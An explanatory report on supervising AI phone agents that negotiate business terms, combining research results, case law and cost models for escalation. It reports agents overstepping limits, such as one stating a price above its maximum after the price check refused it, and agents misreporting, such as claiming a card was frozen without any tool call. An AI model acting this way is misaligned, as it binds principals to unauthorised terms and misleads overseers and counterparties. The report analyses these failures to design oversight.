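# Human Oversight of AI Phone Agents That Negotiate Business Terms

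## How a phone agent negotiates and where people can supervise it

A voice agent is software that uses a language model (an AI system that reads and produces text or speech) to hold spoken phone conversations, and that can act in a company's systems, for instance by saving a booking. Some companies now let voice agents negotiate. The agent phones a trucking company about a freight rate, or a borrower about a repayment plan, and may settle the terms before any employee has reviewed them. The company or person the agent negotiates for is the principal, and the other side is the counterparty. The agent can get a fact wrong or make a promise it had no authority to make, and these two mistakes differ in how much harm they do and how soon anyone finds them. How well people can prevent or repair either one depends on how the software works and when a person can step in.

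Several examples from 2026 come from freight brokers, companies that find trucks for other firms' goods. *Circle Logistics x HappyRobot* (Becker, 2026), written by an employee of the vendor, HappyRobot, describes a broker that began two years earlier with a pilot for incoming calls from carriers (trucking companies) and has since extended the software to several departments. Forkast, a news site, lists freight rate negotiation among the calls that HappyRobot's agents handle. Fura (2026), a logistics company in Cincinnati, has an agent phone carriers but leaves the negotiating to its staff. Outside freight, TechTarget's *How agentic AI modernizes outbound sales campaigns* describes agents that renew orders and pass complex negotiations to a person. Banks and telecom companies were among the earliest adopters of voice AI, according to Business Standard, but the uses it lists are routine requests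 such as bill payments.

### One call, from dialling to written confirmation

Suppose a broker needs a truck to carry shelving from Dallas to Atlanta on Thursday and has a phone agent call a carrier to negotiate the rate. The agent in this example follows a real design. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) compared three voice agents that negotiated freight rates with a simulated carrier. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops such software. The carrier's side consisted of recordings of one speaker, played without a telephone network, so a real call would be harder for the agents to follow.

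Before the agent dials, the broker's staff enter the load details, a target price of $1,800 and a maximum of $2,000. They also add a rule that the agent may accept a carrier's price up to the maximum but must never pay more than the carrier asks. In the design that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, the language model has no access to the maximum. It must submit each price to a separate program, which returns only "accepted" or "rejected". The maximum is therefore a hard limit, meaning a bound on price or terms that ordinary code enforces outside the language model.

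The agent dials, and a dispatcher at the trucking company picks up. The language model writes a greeting and an offer of $1,750, and speech synthesis turns the text into a voice. The dispatcher answers, "I'd need nineteen fifteen, and my driver can't load before ten." Speech recognition turns her words into text while another component detects whether she has finished. This is difficult because people pause in the middle of sentences. Responding sooner risks cutting them off, while waiting longer delays the reply. In one of the tested agents, the detector wrongly predicted more speech in almost a third of the responses and waited its full 2.5 seconds.

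The transcript of the dispatcher's answer reads "I'd need 1950". The second half of her sentence is missing.

The language model receives this text together with its instructions and the conversation so far. It can produce words to speak or a tool call, an instruction that makes another system do something. It calls the price check with $1,950, and the program returns "accepted". The agent says, "We can do nineteen fifty. Do we have a deal?" The dispatcher says, "Sure." A second tool call saves the booking at $1,950, with pickup at 8 a.m., the time in the original load details. After the call, the broker's system sends a written confirmation of the agreed terms.

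Every figure could still change until the agent saved the booking. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, call this point the commitment boundary, where a provisional reading of someone's speech becomes a stored record, a plan or a request that a system can execute. They also distinguish stopping the agent's speech from cancelling its action. If the dispatcher shouts "wait" half a second after the agent saves the booking, the agent may well stop talking without cancelling it.

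An agent can also register a deal before the counterparty has agreed to anything. Popoca Moran and colleagues played recordings of short acknowledgements such as "ok" while their agents were talking. In one call, the carrier had asked for 18,000 pesos, and the agent had begun to say that it could go up to sixteen thousand and something when the recorded "Ok" played. The agent then registered a deal at 16,500. On default settings, two of the three agents did this, in 5 of their 30 calls. The conversation log contained the agent's whole planned message, including a closing question about whether the two sides agreed, although the agent had spoken only the beginning. In the text sent to the language model, the "Ok" came directly after that question, so the carrier appeared to have accepted.

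### Missed details and wrong commitments

The Dallas call contains both kinds of error. A missed detail is a fact relevant to the deal that the agent did not ask for, did not record or recorded wrongly. The ten o'clock loading time is one, because the dispatcher stated it but it is missing from the booking. If the shelving needs a 53-foot trailer and the agent did not ask about the trailer, its length is another.

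A wrong commitment is a term or promise that the agent states to the counterparty but that the principal did not authorise or cannot carry out. The agent could have made one without mishearing anything if it had told the dispatcher that the Atlanta warehouse, which is closed at weekends, would unload her truck on Saturday.

The price shows how the first error can turn into the second. "Nineteen fifteen" became 1950 in the transcript, which at that stage was only a wrong record in the broker's system. Then the agent offered $1,950 aloud as the price of the deal. This was $35 more than the carrier had asked, and the broker had forbidden the agent to pay more than the asking price. The hard limit of $2,000 did not block the offer because the offer was below it. Code that compared the offer with the carrier's asking price would have passed it too, since the asking price on file was also 1950.

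A read-back repeats a recorded value to the speaker so that she can confirm or correct it. The agent's sentence looked rather like one, but the dispatcher had little reason to correct a mistake in her favour. If she had asked for $1,950 and heard "nineteen fifteen", she would probably have objected at once. So a confusion between fifteen and fifty is likely to be corrected only when it would leave the speaker worse off.

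Popoca Moran and colleagues recorded a similar case. Their carrier said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". In most calls with two of the agents, speech recognition dropped the "five hundred" and the language model continued with 18,000. In some of them, it told the carrier that it understood he was looking for that amount. The researchers traced the error to the transcript, which the language model had repeated. They tested only one scripted line, 13 times per agent, so the results show that errors can arise this way but not how common they are. They suggest that the agent repeat the amount and ask for confirmation before it checks any price.

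### What speech changes

When an agent negotiates by email, an employee can read each draft before it is sent, and the counterparty will not notice an hour's delay. A phone call has no such pause. Once the dispatcher has heard "nineteen fifty", the agent can apologise for the figure, but the dispatcher already knows it.

A phone agent also has only about a second to decide what to say. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 0.2 seconds. The agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested had median waits of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, but part of that time was spent transmitting audio and detecting the end of a turn, and a tool call added about a second. In the two agents whose language model the researchers could time separately, the model took about 0.7 seconds to produce the first piece of a reply.

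Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, measured how this affects performance on customer-service tasks. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85% of them. Three voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026 completed 31–51% with clean audio, and 26–38% once the researchers added noise, accents and interruptions. Mishearing explains only part of the gap between text and voice. With clean audio, the voice models came close to text models that answer without reasoning first, so much of the gap seems to come from the lack of time to reason.

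### A chain of models or a single one

An agent's design determines whether its sentences can be checked before the counterparty hears them. The Dallas agent is a cascade, which *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a chain of three models. The first transcribes the caller, the second is a language model that decides what to do and say, and the third voices the reply. A speech-to-speech system centres on one model that takes in and produces audio. It can respond faster and use tone of voice, which a transcript discards, but the parts of a cascade are often easier to control or replace.

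A cascade passes text between its stages, and code can inspect that text. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this design for developers who want to run policy checks and generate speech only after an answer has been approved. Someone still has to build the checks, and waiting for a complete reply lengthens the silence on the line.

With a speech-to-speech model, the check runs while the agent is speaking. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes code that examines a transcript of the reply as the model produces it, by default every 100 characters, and cuts the reply off if it breaks a rule. Producing the transcript usually takes less time than speaking it, so the cut "often" comes before the listener hears the offending words. That may be good enough for a banned word, but it is a weak guarantee for a price. Checks on the caller's words are even less certain, because the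 transcript of those words can arrive after the reply has started, and OpenAI advises developers to treat it as a rough guide, not an exact copy of how the model interpreted the audio.

GPT-Live, the third agent in the freight comparison, combines the two designs. It is an OpenAI speech model that listens and talks at the same time and hands its tool calls to a separate text model, so it can keep talking while a tool runs. It started speaking before the result came back in 79 of the 121 responses that depended on a price or compensation check. Much of this early speech is harmless. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a test of voice agents that use tools, reports that one model nearly always says something like "Let me check on that" first. But in one call GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos, above the maximum of 21,000, after the price check had rejected the amounts it tried. A hard limit on a tool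 restricts only what passes through the tool, so a model that can speak without waiting for the result can still state a price that the code has refused.

GPT-Live also misheard fewer amounts than the two cascades. On this evidence, switching from a cascade to a model like GPT-Live may reduce missed details but give a company less control over what its agent promises.

### Four points at which a person can act

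An automated agent agrees to terms itself, and people review them afterwards, if at all. When the agent is supervised, a person monitors the call or must approve terms before they become binding. Some software offers both modes. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* describes an agent that does not work by phone but can either recommend terms for human review or negotiate renewals by itself within approved limits.

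**Before the call**, staff decide which loads the agent may handle, the highest rate it may offer and what else it may offer. In the freight experiment, the agent could choose non-monetary concessions from an authorised list, and a tool gave it the exact wording. These decisions apply to every call without slowing it down, but staff cannot plan for details that emerge only during a call, such as a driver being free only from ten.

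**During the call**, a supervisor can listen and take over. The agent can also start an escalation, which means handing the call or a decision to a person, for example when a carrier insists on $2,300. The supervisor hears each sentence when the dispatcher does, so she can correct "nineteen fifty" but cannot prevent it. Escalations lower containment, the call-centre term for the share of calls that the automated system finishes without a person. A company that counts only finished calls would count the Dallas call as a success.

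**Before terms bind**, a person can approve or reject the booking. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes pausing a sensitive action until a person or a policy approves or rejects it, and the company's voice software lets developers mark a tool so that it waits for such a decision. Here the broker would mark the tool that saves the booking. But a screen that displays "$1,950, maximum $2,000" gives the approver no reason to refuse. The agent has also already said "We can do nineteen fifty", so her refusal would stop the booking without withdrawing the spoken offer, unless the designers had the agent say that the price awaited approval. Whether the spoken offer binds the broker despite her refusal is a legal question.

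**After the call**, a reviewer can compare what the two sides said with what the system did. These can differ completely, as in Meyer and colleagues' example of an agent that tells a bank customer her card is frozen without having made any tool call. For the Dallas call, though, the reviewer needs the audio. The transcript, the booking and the written confirmation all have $1,950 and none mentions ten o'clock, so checking them against each other will show no discrepancy.

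## Air Canada's chatbot and the law on who is bound by an agent's words

A company can owe money for what its software told someone even if the conversation produced no contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed. The chatbot communicated by text and negotiated nothing, so the case covers only part of the question about the Dallas call. The rest depends on contract law, most of which is older than language models.

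### A refund promised in a chat window

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for travel after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

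Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could claim it afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98, then one back for $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the two sides could not settle the dispute.

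The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. A claimant must show that the other party owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that relying on the statement was reasonable and that the reliance caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that the claimant had proven all five. An airline owes its customers a duty of care, and Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

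Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. The link did not help the airline either, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but that defence failed because the airline never filed the relevant text as evidence.

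Moffatt's account of the phone call settled the amount. Air Canada was in the best position to prove what the bereavement fare would have been, and because it offered no figure, Rivers accepted $380. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. (The components listed in the decision actually give $670.88. Two of the additions are $10 out, both in the airline's favour.)

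### What the case leaves open

Rivers found Air Canada liable because it had been careless, and a company that could show thorough testing and prompt correction might have had a defence. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) therefore summarises the ruling too broadly when it says companies are liable for what their AI systems state on their behalf, whether the statement was intentional or the model was filling a gap in its knowledge. The case does not settle how much care a language model requires, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

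The case also concerned a published policy that was the same for every passenger. A negotiated price exists only in the conversation, so the Dallas dispatcher cannot check it on a web page. That makes her reliance on the agent's words easier to defend than Moffatt's. But she does this for a living and knows the going rates, so a court may expect more scepticism from her than from a grieving traveller.

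The remedy could differ too. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put the claimant where she would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract are meant to put her where she would have been if the promise had been kept. Suppose the dispatcher turned down another load at $1,850 because the agent had promised her $1,950, and the broker then backed out. If her truck stood idle and both jobs would have cost her the same to run, a contract claim would be worth $100 more, but it would require proof of an agreement, which Moffatt's misrepresentation claim did not.

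In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled against a user who claimed that an AI system's promise was binding. The user, surnamed Liang, had asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. The court held that an AI system has no legal standing and so cannot independently make a binding expression of intent. It added, according to Sixth Tone, that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on the company's behalf.

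That second reason limits how far other companies can rely on the ruling. The developer ran a general information service and had never asked its software to offer anyone money, whereas a broker instructs its agent to make offers. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, which notes that neither side appealed, concludes that hallucinated promises do not bind AI providers. Even if that holds for developers in China, it does not follow for a company whose agent does business in its name.

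Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a car dealer that went back on its chatbot's offer. But courts do not yet seem to have ruled on a price that a voice agent agreed to by phone, so the best guide for now is general contract law.

### Apparent authority and secret limits

An employee can bind her company to terms it has permitted her to accept. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, she can also bind it to terms it has not permitted if the company's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that she had permission. Her own assurance that she has permission is not enough.

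Strictly speaking, the doctrine concerns people, and software is not a legal person. A court would either apply it by analogy or treat the software as the broker's tool and its offers as the broker's own. Either way, much would depend on what a reasonable dispatcher could conclude from the call.

The broker had its agent phone in the broker's name, describe a load and bargain over the rate. The dispatcher, who did not know about the $2,000 maximum, could reasonably conclude that the agent was allowed to agree a rate near the market price. If the agent had offered her $2,100, breaking its limit as GPT-Live did in the freight experiment, the broker could not easily escape the deal by showing her the agent's internal settings. The broker could more easily escape a promise to hire her whole fleet for a year, because nobody expects such a promise from a call about one load.

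A company that wants human approval to have legal effect should have its agent announce the requirement before any price comes up. If the agent opens the call with "any rate we discuss needs approval from our office", the dispatcher can no longer assume that the agent can close the deal, and "We can do nineteen fifty" becomes a proposal. Without that warning, an employee who later rejects the booking may be rejecting a contract that already exists.

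Even if the agent had neither kind of authority, the company may still be liable for what it said. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists other claims that a chatbot's statement can support, including misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case, and estoppel, which can stop a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. These claims have separate requirements, so a statement that doesn't change a contract can still mislead a customer and cost the company money.

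### The American statute on electronic contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, addressed contracts made by machines long before people could negotiate with them. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does, can form a contract with another such program or with an individual. The broker therefore cannot escape the Dallas deal merely because no employee knew of it. In the drafters' view, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

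It is less clear whether the act covers phone calls. It applies to electronic records and signatures, and the drafters' comments exclude speech that survives only in human memory. But the comments count voicemail and audio recordings as electronic records, and accept that a voice on an answering machine can be a signature if the speaker intended it as one. If the broker records the Dallas call, the recording, the transcript and the saved booking should all qualify.

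The act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer this agreement from their conduct, but a dispatcher who thought the caller was a person could dispute having agreed. Even if the act did not apply, the deal might still bind both sides, because American law generally enforces oral contracts for services, with some exceptions.

Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of a mistake she made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. So if the dispatcher said "fifteen" when she meant "fifty", she might be able to cancel the effect of her mistake. She could lose that right if the agent read the number back to her, because she would then have had an opportunity to correct it.

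The broker has no equivalent right when its own software mishears. The drafters' comments call this a system error and leave it to any error-checking procedure the parties have agreed on, or otherwise to the general law of mistake. A company's contract cannot remove the individual's right to cancel, and it cannot exclude the law of mistake. Minnesota's version, enacted in 2000, is one that includes this restriction.

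The parties can agree on a checking procedure. A broker and a carrier that deal with each other every week, for example, could agree that the agent repeats each figure and waits for a clear yes. If one side follows the procedure and the other ignores it, the first can avoid the effect of a mistaken record, provided that the other would have found the error by following the procedure. But the rule concerns errors in electronic records sent between the parties, so it is again uncertain whether it applies to live speech.

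### The UN model law and unexpected actions

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a commentary (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the automated system did. Article 7 attributes the system's actions to whoever uses the system to perform them, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. The commentary suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits from the action. If a broker rents its agent from a software vendor, these factors would usually point to the broker as the user.

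Spoken agreements fit the Model Law better than they fit the American statute. The Model Law covers automated systems that generate or process "data messages", defined as information generated, sent, received or stored by electronic or similar means. Storage is only one of the alternatives, so synthetic speech on a phone line appears to qualify even if nobody records it. But the commentary's examples are websites, chatbots, trading platforms and the like, so a court would itself have to conclude that the definition covers telephone speech.

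A company cannot disown an action merely because it was unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes a narrow exception. The counterparty may not rely on the action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

The Dallas broker would struggle with the first condition, which turns on what it could reasonably have expected. The commentary says that information about the system's design and operation may be relevant, and speech recognition is known to confuse "fifteen" with "fifty". A company that has tested its agent and seen it mishear prices can hardly argue later that a misheard price was unexpected. This seems to penalise testing, which is slightly awkward, but a company that did no testing would presumably be told that it should have.

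The second condition depends on how odd the term sounds to the counterparty. A dispatcher who is offered $19,150 for a load worth about $1,900 knows something has gone wrong, but if she is offered $1,950, she may think the broker is in a hurry.

The parties can override both articles by agreement, so companies that trade regularly can write their own rules on who bears the risk. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for this purpose at the European Law Institute, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

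### Undoing a mistaken term

Courts are reluctant to release a party from a contract because of its own mistake, since otherwise nobody could rely on an agreed price. The usual American rule allows release if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal, made a material difference and was not a risk the mistaken party had to bear. The rule also requires either that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

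*Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939) is a well-known example from English law. The sellers meant to offer hare skins at a price per piece but quoted the same figure per pound. There were about three skins to the pound, so the quoted price was roughly a third of what they intended. The buyers accepted and sued when the skins did not arrive. They lost because the earlier negotiations had used prices per piece, so they must have realised the offer was a mistake.

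The Dallas dispatcher heard an offer above her asking price, which brokers do not normally make, so she arguably had reason to suspect a mistake. But $35 is hardly a material difference on a load this size, and it is too little to sue over. If such a dispute did reach court, the court could well decide that a broker who uses software to recognize spoken prices bears the risk of its errors.

The law of mistake is most useful for large, obvious errors, such as $19,150, which a hard limit usually blocks anyway. A small, plausible error gets past the limit and is then difficult to undo in court, so a company has to depend on read-backs and call reviews to catch it.

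When both sides use software, there may be no person present to notice a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court dealt with trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. The majority considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that the other side would be acting under a mistake, so the majority upheld the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of the price would at once have seen an error. If courts applied the majority's approach to two negotiating voice agents, a company might keep a bargain that no employee could have accepted in good faith.

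A missed detail, such as the ten o'clock loading time, raises a different problem because the broker could be bound by a term it does not know about. The dispatcher stated the time before she accepted the price, so a court that listened to the recording could find that both sides agreed to it, even though the broker's system has 8 a.m. The broker may also have already promised the warehouse an earlier truck.

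### What a written confirmation changes

A written confirmation gives the dispatcher a chance to see "8 a.m." in print and object. If she does not, her position gets worse. When both parties sign a document as the final statement of their deal, American courts generally will not let either use earlier conversations to contradict it. A court can still correct a document that fails to express what both sides had agreed, but it will expect strong evidence, which here would be the recording.

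An unsigned confirmation has less effect, though how much varies. In US sales of goods between merchants, a recipient who has reason to know what the confirmation contains and does not object in writing within ten days can no longer use the lack of a written contract as a defence. The sender still has to prove that there was a deal. Freight is a service, so this rule would not apply to the Dallas call. German commercial law goes further. A business that stays silent after receiving a confirmation of an oral agreement can be bound by the document's terms, unless the sender acted in bad faith or departed so far from the conversation that no one could expect consent. The freight trade uses its own document, the rate confirmation.

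If the call produced a contract at $1,950, the broker's confirmation for $1,915 is only a request to change it. This is different if the agent made clear that there would be no deal until both sides had confirmed in writing. EU law allows member states to impose that arrangement on phone sales to consumers. Where they do, the trader must confirm its offer, and the consumer is not bound until she has signed it or consented in writing.

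Confirmations do not show what the agent was allowed to agree to. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt although its user told it only to look for one. The shop, the payment service and the agent's provider may all hold accurate records, yet nothing in them links the charge to the task the user set. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. A broker would do well to store the audio of each call with the price limit and instructions that applied to it, particularly if the broker may later dispute with its software vendor who was at fault for an offer.

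### Telling people that an AI is calling

Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a company generally needs prior consent to call a mobile phone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and federal rules require written consent for marketing calls. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. The consent rule also covers home lines but not ordinary business landlines, so a broker's agent may need consent to call an owner-driver's mobile but not to call the office of a large carrier. It does not apply when the carrier phones the broker. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the commission's reading of the statute, and some may distinguish a voice that converses from one that plays a message.

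Federal rules require an artificial-voice call to identify the business behind it, but they contain no general duty to disclose that the voice is AI. Some states require more disclosure to consumers, a category that does not include a dispatcher negotiating for her employer. In Utah, a business must disclose its use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and in Maine it must notify consumers who could reasonably mistake the software for a person.

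US federal law requires only one party's consent to record a call. California requires everyone's consent if the call is confidential, so an agent that may reach people there should announce the recording at the start.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems meant to interact with people to inform them, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and protects dispatchers and consumers alike. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing calls made to individuals by automated systems without human intervention, but leaves the protection of companies largely to national law. It also lets member states permit recordings that serve as evidence of a commercial transaction, although data-protection law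 still applies to them.

Disclosing that the caller is an AI can help the company that makes the call. If a dispatcher knows she is talking to software and continues, she has a harder time arguing later that she never agreed to deal electronically.

### Does the law require a human supervisor?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can monitor a system, override its output and stop it, but this duty of human oversight applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. Commercial negotiation is not on the high-risk list, so the duty does not normally cover an agent that agrees freight rates with carriers or renews supply contracts.

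The list does include some related uses. It covers systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, which could include a debt-collection agent if it makes such an assessment before offering a repayment plan. It covers systems that decide the terms of someone's employment, so an agent that negotiates salaries with job applicants may qualify. It also covers systems intended to recognise emotions from biometric data such as the voice, and a company could unintentionally acquire one by buying an agent that adjusts its offers when a caller sounds desperate.

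Even for these uses, the duty is not yet in force. Amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as machinery.

UNCITRAL's Model Law does not itself impose an oversight duty and leaves the matter to other legislation. A California rule on access to a person takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), it requires businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or else call them back. The rule concerns customer service and does not determine who may agree a price.

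For individuals in the EU, the older General Data Protection Regulation may matter more. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the company's justification is that the person consented or that the decision was necessary for a contract with her, she can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. A borrower whose repayment plan an agent has refused could have these rights, but the dispatcher probably would not, because he is negotiating for a trucking company.

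## What each kind of error costs and when to hand the call to a person

After the call, the law determines who pays for an agent's mistake. During the call, the company has to decide whether a mistake is likely and expensive enough to justify bringing in a person. Bringing one in every time would leave little reason to use the agent, but never doing so would mean paying for every error it makes.

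### A threshold for wrong commitments

Suppose the agent is about to promise the Dallas dispatcher that the Atlanta warehouse will unload her truck on Saturday. Let *p* be the probability that this promise is wrong, *W* what it costs the broker if it is, and *H* the cost of handing the call to an employee. If the agent goes ahead, the expected cost is *p* × *W*. If it hands over, the cost is *H*, assuming for the moment that the employee makes no mistakes. Handing over is cheaper when

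*p* × *W* > *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H*/*W*.

The dollar amounts and probabilities in the Dallas example are invented. The employee needs 12 minutes and earns $30 an hour, so *H* is $6. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which deals with content moderation, also calculates the cost of human review as review time multiplied by the hourly rate. If the warehouse is closed, the driver waits until Monday and the broker pays $300 in compensation, so the threshold is 6/300, or 2%. At a risk of 1%, the expected loss is $3 and the agent should carry on. At 5%, the expected loss is $15 and the agent should hand over the call.

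*W* should include later losses as well as the first bill. A carrier who feels cheated may stop answering the broker's calls, and a court may award damages, as the tribunal did against Air Canada.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of confidence. The agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *H*/*W*, which is 98% here. The paper proves that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the agent's estimate of that probability is accurate.

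### A person who can also be wrong

The employee might also wrongly promise Saturday unloading. If she does so with probability *e*, handing over costs *H* + *e* × *W*, and the threshold rises to *e* + *H*/*W*. With *e* at 1%, the agent should hand over above 3% instead of 2%. If she is wrong as often as the agent, handing over is never worth the cost, however large *W* is.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, arrives at this formula for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. The small model should pass the work on when its estimated chance of success falls below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the larger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of asking and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. The two rules are the same when *q* = 1 − *e*, *γ* = *H* and *L* = *W*. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) likewise suggests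 a cost for deferring to an expert that combines a charge for the expert's errors with a fixed fee.

The employee's average error rate is too low to use as *e*, because an agent that works properly hands over the difficult calls, on which she will do worse than her average. She may also repeat the agent's errors. In Shaikh's basic model, the helper's chance of being right does not depend on what happened before the handover, but on a phone call it easily can. An employee who takes over the Dallas call and reads "carrier asks $1,950" on her screen will probably agree to $1,950. The broker has then spent $6 on a check that relies on the same wrong transcript. To catch the error, she has to ask the dispatcher for the price again.

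### What a missed detail costs

The dispatcher said her driver could not load before ten, and the booking has 8 a.m. Somebody may notice this before it does any harm. If *d* is the chance of finding the error in time, *k* the cost of repairing it and *L* the loss otherwise, the expected cost of the missed detail is

*d* × *k* + (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Suppose that nine times out of ten the dispatcher reads the written confirmation and phones back, and moving the appointment takes $5 of someone's time. The tenth time, the driver arrives at ten, the warehouse has given away the loading slot, and the broker pays $150. The expected cost is 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $150 = $19.50. Dividing $6 by $19.50 gives a threshold of about 31%. So the agent should keep the call even if there is a 25% chance that it has the loading time wrong, but it should not make the Saturday promise at a 3% risk.

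Some missed details need a person too, just as wrong commitments do. Suppose a food company phones the broker about a refrigerated load and the agent records the wrong temperature. Nobody compares the setting with the original request, so the chance of finding the error before the food spoils is 0.1, and the cargo is worth $40,000. If the repair still costs $5 when the error is found in time, the expected cost is slightly over $36,000. The threshold falls to about 0.02%, or one call in 6,000.

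By contrast, the wrong price commitment in the Dallas call, "We can do nineteen fifty," cost the broker only $35 more than the carrier had asked for.

| Error | Expected cost if it happens | Hand over if the risk exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed temperature | about $36,000 | 0.02% |
| Promise of Saturday unloading | $300 | 2% |
| Price $35 too high | $35 | 17% |
| Missed loading time | $19.50 | 31% |

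Errors are expensive when people discover them late and cannot undo them. Wrong commitments are often expensive because the counterparty hears them at once and may start to rely on them before the company knows. But if the agent withdraws the Saturday promise in its next sentence, before the dispatcher has planned anything around it, the promise costs almost nothing. Missed details are often cheap because someone checks the booking before the truck leaves, but no one checked the temperature.

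The company can also reduce the expected cost without making the agent mishear less often. If the written confirmation displays the temperature and the food company's staff check it, *d* might rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and the expected cost of a wrong temperature would fall from $36,000 to about $4,000.

### When a read-back is cheaper

The agent can also ask the dispatcher to confirm a detail instead of carrying on or handing over the call. Reading the detail back takes a few seconds of the dispatcher's time. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a test of voice agents that collect details from simulated callers, mispronounced words led to more requests for spelling and added 26 seconds, which is worth about 22 cents for someone who earns $30 an hour.

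If a read-back costs 25 cents and catches 80% of errors, then for a term that would cost $300 if misheard, it pays for itself once the risk of error exceeds about 0.1%, because 0.8 × $300 × 0.1% is roughly 25 cents. The read-back misses a fifth of errors, so a $6 handover to a person becomes the better choice above a risk of about 9.6%. Without the option of a read-back, that threshold was 2%. For the loading time, a handover is never better than a read-back, even if the agent is certain to have misheard.

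*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for voice agents in general. An agent should act without asking only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − *κ*/(*G* + *C*), where *κ* is the effort of answering a question, *G* the gain from a correct action and *C* the loss from a wrong one. With *G* at 1 and *κ* at 0.3, an easily reversed action with a *C* of 1 requires 85% certainty, and an irreversible one with a *C* of 10 requires 97%.

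They also allow for questions that fail, because a user may mishear, answer vaguely or leave. In their model, a failed question ends in silence, and the only loss is that the agent doesn't carry out the request. A busy dispatcher on a noisy line might instead say "yeah, sure" to the wrong number, which is more worrying because the error then looks confirmed.

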